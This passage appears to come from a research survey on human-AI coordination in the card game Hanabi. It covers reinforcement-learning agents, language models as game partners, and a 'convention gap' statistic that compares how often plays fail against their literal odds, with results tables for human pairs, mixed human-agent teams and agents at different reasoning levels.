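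Off-Belief agents have scored very differently with different substitutes for human partners. A level 4 agent averaged 21.0 points with the 2025 proxies. According to Hu, Wu and colleagues, methods of this kind scored only about 16 with a clone similar to theirs, which learned from more ordinary players. In the contest that Kantack won, an Off-Belief agent averaged about 12.5 with people. These gaps make it risky to read 21.0 as a forecast for people in general, but they do not measure any proxy's error, because the versions of the agent and the scoring rules may differ.

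### Language models as partners

A large language model learns from human text, which probably includes discussions of Hanabi, so it might pick up human habits without game records. Researchers first used one to guide the training of a separate agent, not to play the game itself. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, gave a 2022 version of GPT-3.5 an instruction, such as "play the cards whose colour your partner names". They asked the model which responses to each kind of partner action fitted the instruction, and training nudged the agent towards those responses.

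Ten people then played with these agents under strict scoring. They averaged 7.8 points with an agent whose instruction they had not seen and 18.7 with one whose instruction they had read. Six of the ten games without the instruction ended on a third misplay, compared with one of the ten with it. Two agents with opposite conventions were each used in both conditions, so the gain came mainly from knowing the agent's convention. Participants rated the agents as more predictable once they had read the instruction. Ten games per condition is very few, but the effect is large.

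Dizdarević and colleagues described the human conventions to DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025 that reasons at length before it answers. The description raised its average score with the two-player proxies from 5.4 to 9.9, but at least half of its two-player games scored zero with or without it. In three-player games the description made almost no difference. Because of the cost, they ran only 100 games with DeepSeek-R1, compared with 1,000 for the other agents.

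The broadest comparison is *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 models released in 2024 and 2025. In most games, every player was a copy of the same model. Teams had two to five players, with ten games for each team size. The study used partial scoring and three kinds of prompt.

- **Watson** gives the model the current position and what the hints have directly said.
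- **Sherlock** adds a list of the identities that earlier hints leave open for each card, along with advice on strategy and an instruction to work out probabilities.
- **Mycroft** takes away the list. The model has to keep its own notes on what each player knows and pass them on to its next turn.

Models that reason at length did much better than the others. With the Watson prompt, they generally averaged more than 13 points, while the rest stayed below 10. The best of them, including o3, Grok-3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro (all from 2025), averaged roughly 15 to 18 with the Sherlock prompt. When the models had to keep their own notes, o3 lost about 1.2 points and o4-mini, also from 2025, lost about 3.7. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in tracking the literal information, a step that comes before working out what a partner meant. Some models made even simpler mistakes. One played a green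 5 on a stack that stood at 2 and wrote that this would raise the score by three.

In one set of games, a single Grok-3-mini joined teams of o4-mini. The mixed teams' average score fell between the 11.3 points of all-o4-mini teams and the 14.9 of all-Grok-3-mini teams. Scores did not collapse as they did when Hu and colleagues paired separately trained SAD networks, perhaps because both models learned from similar human text. But this result covers only one pair of models, and Ramesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

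They also compared the models with 80,699 human games that players had logged on BoardGameGeek, and the best models scored near the 25th percentile. As with the human experts in the 2022 test, these human scores measure how well people play with their usual partners, not with a language model.

Scores for the same model vary widely between studies. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 points in two-player games with a copy of itself under the Watson prompt, and 5.4 with the proxies. The games with the proxies also used a different prompt and strict scoring. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025 in five-player teams of copies in *LLM-Hanabi*. DeepSeek-R1 came first with 30 out of 100, equivalent to 7.5 out of 25.

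Their study is more useful for its attempt to measure understanding directly. Whenever a model gave a hint, it wrote down its reason and how it expected the receiver to interpret the hint. The receiver wrote down what it thought the hint meant, and another language model judged how well these statements agreed. The match between the hinter's reason and the receiver's interpretation comes close to measuring how legible the hint was.

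Models whose receivers better understood the reasons for hints also scored higher, with a correlation of 0.76. The correlation between score and the hinter's ability to predict the receiver's interpretation was 0.58. Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner matters more than predicting how the partner will interpret you, but 14 models are too few to show that the two correlations differ. The partners were also copies of the same model, which probably made hints easier for them to interpret than for a stranger.

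Neither Ramesh and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues paired a language model with a person, and DeepSeek-R1 played only with proxies in the 2025 challenge. All three studies used models that newer ones have since replaced, so the scores show what language models could do in Hanabi in 2025.

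## Evidence from individual moves in recorded games

Scores and ratings summarize whole games, but a recorded game also includes every hint and what each player knew before playing a card. Researchers can use these records to find plays that the literal information did not justify and see how often those plays worked.

### What players read into a hint

*The Hidden Rules of Hanabi* (Sidji, Smith and Rogerson, 2023) catalogues conventions that human players use. Fukushima and colleagues name three candidate conventions that overlap with them: playing the newest card, giving hints only about cards that the team will eventually play (the good-touch principle), and drawing inferences from the timing of a hint.

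The good-touch principle can make a hint much more informative. Suppose the red stack stands at 2, and a player who sees no other red cards learns that one of their own cards is red. Eight red cards are unaccounted for, and only the two red 3s are playable, so the hint alone gives the card a 25% chance of being playable. If the hinter follows the principle, the card cannot be a leftover red 1 or 2, which leaves five candidates and raises the chance to 40%. The player may become more certain by considering why the hint came now and not three turns later.

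Conventions also cover what players do without a hint. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* gives the example of discarding unidentified cards from oldest to newest, and warns that such rules easily backfire when only one player follows them.

The H-Group, a group of players whose system is popular on the website hanab.live, agrees on its conventions before a game and publishes them. Chen (2023), in *the depth of hanabi*, recalls that his win rate "skyrocketed" after he learned them. He found that even the basic ones are enough for a perfect score in more than half of standard games if the players make few mistakes. But Will, a player who blogs about Hanabi, reports that many people consider conventions cheating or think they make the game too easy. Records from hanab.live are therefore better evidence of what practised players can do than of how people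 usually play.

### Comparing plays with their literal odds

In a preprint from September 2026, Fukushima and colleagues measured how far plays depart from their literal odds, without having to know which conventions the players used. For each card that someone played, they calculated the probability p̂ that it would fail, given only the literal information. The convention gap for a set of plays is

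gap = mean of p̂ − share of plays that failed

If plays should fail 40% of the time based on the literal information but only 10% fail, the gap is +30 percentage points. A negative gap means that plays failed more often than expected.

To find p̂ for card k, a program goes through every hand x that fits the hints and the visible cards:

p̂ = Σ W(x) over hands where card k is unplayable ÷ Σ W(x) over all hands

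The weight W(x) is the number of ways the unseen copies could make up that hand. In the earlier example of a card that is either red or blue, the other cards in the hand carry no information, so only the eight remaining copies need to be counted. Three are playable and five are not, which gives p̂ = 5/8, or 62.5%. A successful play of the card contributes +62.5 points to the average, and a failed one contributes −37.5.

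What a player knows about the rest of their hand can change p̂. Suppose the player also knows that another of their cards is the red 2. Only one copy of the red 2 was left, so the uncertain card must be one of the other seven copies, and p̂ rises to 5/7, or 71%. Fukushima and colleagues found that ignoring such links between cards would overstate the gap in human pairs by two points.

### When the gap has to be zero

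Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold:

1. The shuffle is fair.
2. The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through their literal results, such as which cards a hint touches.
3. The player acts only on what the game has shown them.

The proof uses Bayes' rule. Under the second condition, the partner would have been equally likely to make the same choices with every arrangement of the hidden cards that fits the record. Those choices therefore don't make any arrangement more likely than another, so the literal odds are the true odds. The player's skill in choosing a card then makes no difference, because p̂ already reflects everything the player has seen.

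A partner meets the second condition by picking one of the player's five cards at random and naming its colour or rank. Picking at random from all legal hints does not meet it, because the chance of each hint then depends on the hand. A hand with three colours and three ranks allows six legal hints, each with a one in six chance, while a hand with five of each allows ten, each with a one in ten chance. This random choice therefore reveals a little about the hand, and it produced gaps of 0.1 to 0.5 points in simulations. When Fukushima and colleagues simulated partners that met all three conditions, the gap over 2.06 million plays was −0.01 points.

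A nonzero gap shows that at least one condition failed, but not necessarily the second. The records from hanab.live cannot rule out that players learned something from chat, from how long a partner hesitated, or from having seen the same shuffle before. In the 2017 experiment, 240 of the recorded games used preset decks, which violated the first condition. When the researchers left those games out, people's gaps were still larger with Full and Intentional than with Outer.

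### Human pairs, mixed teams and hand-coded agents

The next table compares plays in human pairs, people's plays with the three agents of the 2017 experiment, and plays in simulated games between hand-coded agents. A play counts as certain if it could not fail, given the literal information.

| | Human pairs | People with agents | Hand-coded agents together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays | 9,017 | 15,472 | 62,479 |
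| Predicted to fail | 31.4% | 39.1% | 8.0% |
| Failed | 5.3% | 22.7% | 8.6% |
| Convention gap (points) | +26.2 | +16.4 | −0.6 |
| Certain plays | 42.1% | 35.1% | 81.7% |
| Gap on all other plays (points) | +45.2 | +25.2 | −3.5 |

People in human pairs took considerable risks if hints are read literally, but these risky plays rarely failed. Only 11% of the cards with a predicted failure rate between 70% and 80% failed.

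The near-zero gap for hand-coded agents is much less informative. An agent that plays only cards that are certain to be playable has a gap of exactly zero, however helpful its partner's hints are, and four of the seven agents played this way. Piers and Van den Bergh took risks, and their uncertain plays failed about as often as predicted. Flawed, the deliberately bad agent, failed on 47.1% of its plays, compared with a prediction of 41.8%. The average of −0.6 combines these different ways of playing, so it does not show that hand-coded agents give each other only literal information.

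The three columns also come from different players, platforms and sets of agents. To get human pairs, Fukushima and colleagues started with the 1,500 most recent two-player games on hanab.live in February 2026. Of these, 1,055 had been completed and could be replayed. They removed 457 of those games because a known bot had played a card, then excluded the plays of 29 more accounts that looked automated or played mostly with bots. Making the screening stricter or looser changed the gap by less than two points.

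*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, a follow-up by Fukushima and Tim Puphal, applied the method to a second collection, the 1,858 two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues had released for their challenge. It found nearly the same gap, +27.6 points. The two collections have no games in common, but both come from hanab.live, and the second contains only games with good scores. The follow-up also has the same first author and method as the original study, so it is not an independent check.

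### The same people with different agents

Comparing the plays people made when partnered with Full, Intentional and Outer avoids most of these problems, because all the games come from one experiment that assigned the agents at random. The last column of the table covers cards that people played immediately after a hint from the agent.

| Partner | Predicted to fail | Failed | Gap (points) | Touched cards that were playable | Failed right after a hint |
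|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 | 57.4% | 7.6% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 | 59.3% | 8.3% |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 | 43.5% | 30.8% |

People took about the same literal risk with all three agents, but more of their gambles succeeded with Full and Intentional. The difference also appeared when the same person played with both kinds of agent. Among people who had played at least one game with each agent, the gap was on average 16.0 points larger with Full, and 18.8 points larger with Intentional, than with Outer. All 22 people who had played at least three games each with Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full. In the same comparison between Intentional and Outer, 20 of 21 people had a larger gap with Intentional.

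These comparisons rule out the possibility that better players happened to get Full and Intentional, though practice could still have affected the results. They do not show which of the two is better, because Full's gap is 3.9 points larger than Intentional's when plays are weighted equally but 0.3 points smaller when participants are.

Outer's hints touched more cards than those of the other agents (1.78 per hint, compared with 1.52) and ruled out more identities across the whole hand (39.0%, compared with about 36%). But they ruled out fewer identities for the cards they touched, and those cards were less often playable. People therefore got the most information from the agent whose hints were least likely to lead to a successful play. Eger and colleagues designed Intentional with this difference between how much a hint reveals and how much it helps in mind, and the recorded moves show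 it.

The failure rate of plays made right after a hint is the closest measure of legibility in these records, since a person who acts at once on a hint and succeeds has probably understood its purpose. The measure is indirect because the person may have played a card the hint didn't touch, or one that earlier hints had already shown to be safe. It also leaves out the times when a person saw no purpose in a hint and discarded.

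### Cards that no hint had touched

People and agents differ most clearly on cards that no hint had touched. The table groups plays by how many hints had touched the card. Each cell shows the predicted failure rate, then the actual one.

| Hints that had touched the card | Human pairs | People with agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% → 22.3% | 72.2% → 84.3% |
| One | 41.1% → 5.5% | 48.9% → 24.2% |
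| Two or more | 3.3% → 1.7% | 8.3% → 7.4% |

In human pairs, plays of untouched cards failed far less often than the literal odds predicted. When people played such cards with an agent, they failed more often than those odds predicted. One likely reason is that the agents usually point out playable cards first, so a card they leave alone is less likely to be playable than the odds suggest, and people who play it overlook this. The excess of failures is clear with Intentional and Outer but uncertain with Full, where people played only 220 untouched cards.

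These plays made up only about 5% of the total in both settings. Cards touched by one hint accounted for 23.2 of the 26.2 points in the human pairs' overall gap. The gap was small for cards touched twice or more because two hints usually settle whether a card is playable, which leaves little room to beat the prediction.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* explains many of the successful plays of untouched cards. People often played one immediately after their partner gave a colour hint about a different card. Based on the literal information alone, the expected failure rate for these 193 plays was 69.6%, but only 5.7% failed. The pattern matches a convention called the finesse, in which a player hints about one card to tell their partner to play another card from an agreed position.

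A finesse would fail with Intentional, whose rules treat a hint as information about only the cards it touches. A person who looked for a finesse in its hints would infer instructions that its rules never produce. A hint that an experienced human partner would understand can therefore mislead when that person plays with an agent.

### More reasoning, larger gaps

Off-Belief agents are useful for checking the measure because agents at each level learn to infer more from earlier moves than those at the level below. Fukushima and colleagues had an agent at each level play 1,000 games with a copy of itself.

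| Level | Predicted to fail | Failed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

The gap grows with each level. Higher levels choose cards that look riskier based on literal information, yet they fail less often than level 1. Level 1 also has a small positive gap. It is trained to take past moves literally, but it still chooses useful hints, which violates the second condition.

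According to the follow-up study, three-quarters of the agent's total gap at level 5 comes from playing cards that its partner has just touched with a colour hint. These make up 40% of its plays. A colour hint doesn't reveal a card's rank, so 41.1% of these plays would be expected to fail, but only 0.8% do, a gap of 40.3 points. People on hanab.live have almost the same gap in this situation, at 40.9 points.

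People differ from the agents mainly in their use of indirect hints such as the finesse, which even level 5 seldom uses. In the situations that both encounter often, people's gaps are not significantly closer to those of level 5 than to those of level 2. The difference therefore seems to come less from the number of reasoning steps than from a kind of hint the agents never learned. This may be because Off-Belief training starts from a player who makes random moves, and such a player would never give a hint about one card to get another played.

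The follow-up also found that clones trained on human games kept the conventions people share with these agents but lost the ones specific to people. A human proxy can therefore match people on the two measures Dizdarević and colleagues checked, how often it gives hints and how much information it has about the cards it plays, and still lack an important habit. An agent that handled finesses badly would not score lower for it when tested with a proxy that lacked that convention.

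### A large gap is not a measure of skill

The human pairs had a larger gap than Level 5 but scored lower, averaging 18.5 points per game compared with Level 5's 24.2. Full and Intentional show the same pattern in their own plays with people. Full had the larger gap, at +16.9 points, but failed on 15.4% of its plays. Intentional had a gap of zero because it almost never played an uncertain card, and it almost never failed.

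The gap can be larger even when more plays fail on the same turns. Fukushima and colleagues asked what would have happened if people playing with Full had always played the most recently hinted card, or the newest one if the hint had touched several. The gap would have been 26.5 points instead of 24.1, but 17.2% of the plays would have failed instead of 14.4%. Cards chosen this way have a higher predicted failure rate, which leaves more room for a gap.

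The gap also doesn't measure how much a team depends on a convention. The follow-up study tested this dependence by stopping level 5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint touched it. Their average score fell by only two points, from 24.1 to 22.1, because they often played the same card a turn later. When the researchers banned all plays of cards for which hints had revealed only the colour, the agents lost 5.8 points.

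When the researchers blocked all eight of the habits that contributed most to the gap, scores fell by 1.84 points, more than twice the 0.77-point total from blocking each one separately. The agents could evidently replace one way of signalling with another as long as some remained. They had no chance to retrain, which might have let them find further substitutes.

### Signalling and listening

Even a reliable positive gap does not establish whether the player understood their partner. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling from positive listening. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend on what it observes or is about to do, and positive listening means that the messages it receives change its behaviour.

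Lowe and colleagues studied simple games in which two agents could exchange messages before acting. They found that some agents' messages gave information about the sender's next action but had no effect on the other agent. Training can produce such messages as a by-product, so a researcher who looked only at the sender would wrongly conclude that the agents were communicating.

A simplified version of Hanabi shows why the convention gap has the same limitation. Each player holds one card, no stack has been started, and we ignore the few cards in view. The hinter names the colour of the partner's card whenever it is a 1 and otherwise makes some other move. The partner plays their card on every turn, whatever the hinter does.

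Three in ten cards of every colour are 1s, so the failure rate predicted from the literal information is always 70%. In 100 turns, the hinter gives about 30 hints. All 30 plays that follow a hint succeed, which gives a gap of +70 points. The other 70 plays all fail, which gives a gap of −30. Over all 100 turns, the predicted and actual numbers of failures are both 70, so the total gap is zero.

The partner ignored every hint, but someone who looked only at the plays after hints would see a large gap and might think the partner understood them. The total alone doesn't show that the hinter was signalling perfectly. If the partner had played only after a hint, the total gap would have been +70 points.

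This kind of cancellation also occurs in real games. When a level 1 Off-Belief agent moved first in games with a level 5 partner, the overall gap on its own plays was +0.1 points. The gap was −19.5 points for cards that no hint had touched, but small positive gaps on the much more numerous touched cards offset this.

The records of human games contain some evidence that people listened to their partners. When people in human pairs played a card, it failed only 5.3% of the time. A card drawn at random from the same hand would have failed 71.7% of the time, almost exactly as predicted, and the card that looked safest on literal information would have failed 15.6% of the time. The cards people chose failed less often than the safest-looking ones despite looking riskier on average, so people must have relied on something besides the literal odds.

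With Full, the card that looked safest by the literal odds would have failed 22.5% of the time, compared with 14.4% for the card people chose. With Outer, the figures were 35.8% and 34.4%, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Choosing a card other than the one that looked safest therefore helped people with Full, but gained them little or nothing with Outer.

The timing of hints also helped to predict which card people would play. Fukushima and colleagues built a statistical model of these choices in human pairs. When the model used only the literal odds, it typically gave the chosen card a probability of about 50%, compared with 20% for guessing among five cards. Adding how recently a hint had touched each card raised this to about 62%. Part of the improvement disappeared when the model also included how many hints had touched each card and its position in the hand.

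A receiver can listen in this sense without understanding the hints. Fukushima and colleagues simulated a receiver that simply plays the hinted card, and its gap reached 15.5 points with a partner that hints at playable cards. The hints change what this receiver does, so it listens by the definition of Lowe and colleagues, but it has no model of why its partner gave them.

Lowe and colleagues propose to measure listening by changing the message, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the other agent acts differently. In Hanabi, replacing "red" with "3" would also change the literal information, so a different response would show only that the player had used the hint in some way. A better test might give the same hint two turns earlier or later and leave the cards unchanged. If the player's choice changed, the timing must have meant something to them.

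### What happens when the partner changes

A pair can have a large gap for several reasons. Both players may have learned the same convention before they met, or one may have picked up the other's habits during play. Or the player may follow a fixed rule, such as always playing the newest touched card, while the partner has learned to choose hints that suit it. Fukushima and colleagues point out that the gap does not show which of these happened, and that finding out would take an intervention, such as swapping partners.

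A researcher could have two people play several games together and then replace one of them without announcing it. The explanations predict different changes in the remaining player's gap.

| How the pair coordinated | New partner with the same conventions | New partner with other conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Both knew a convention beforehand | Gap stays the same | Gap falls |
| The player had adapted to the partner | Gap falls, then recovers as the player learns | Gap falls, then recovers as the player learns |
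| The partner had adapted to the player | Gap falls and recovers only if the new partner adapts | Gap falls and recovers only if the new partner adapts |

If the new partner were a program that does not learn, the result would be easier to interpret, because only the person could be responsible for a recovery. The pair had probably developed habits of their own if the gap fell equally with every new partner, but had probably relied on what the community teaches if it fell only with partners from outside the community.

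In the first five turns of recorded games, human pairs already had a gap of 18.3 points, compared with 6.8 for level 5 Off-Belief agents. This suggests that the people began with shared conventions rather than developing them during the game. But the 425 games came from only 95 pairs, so many partners had played together before and could have already adapted to each other.

The 2017 experiment comes closer to a swap, because a participant's agent could change from game to game without notice. Changing between Full and Intentional, which choose hints in the same way, resembles meeting a new partner with the same conventions. People's gaps were about the same with these two agents and smaller with Outer, as expected if people had a general habit of treating hints as invitations to play. However, 122 of the 228 participants met only one of the agents, and few people had time to adapt to an agent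 before it changed. A proper test would need many people to play long runs of games before and after each swap.
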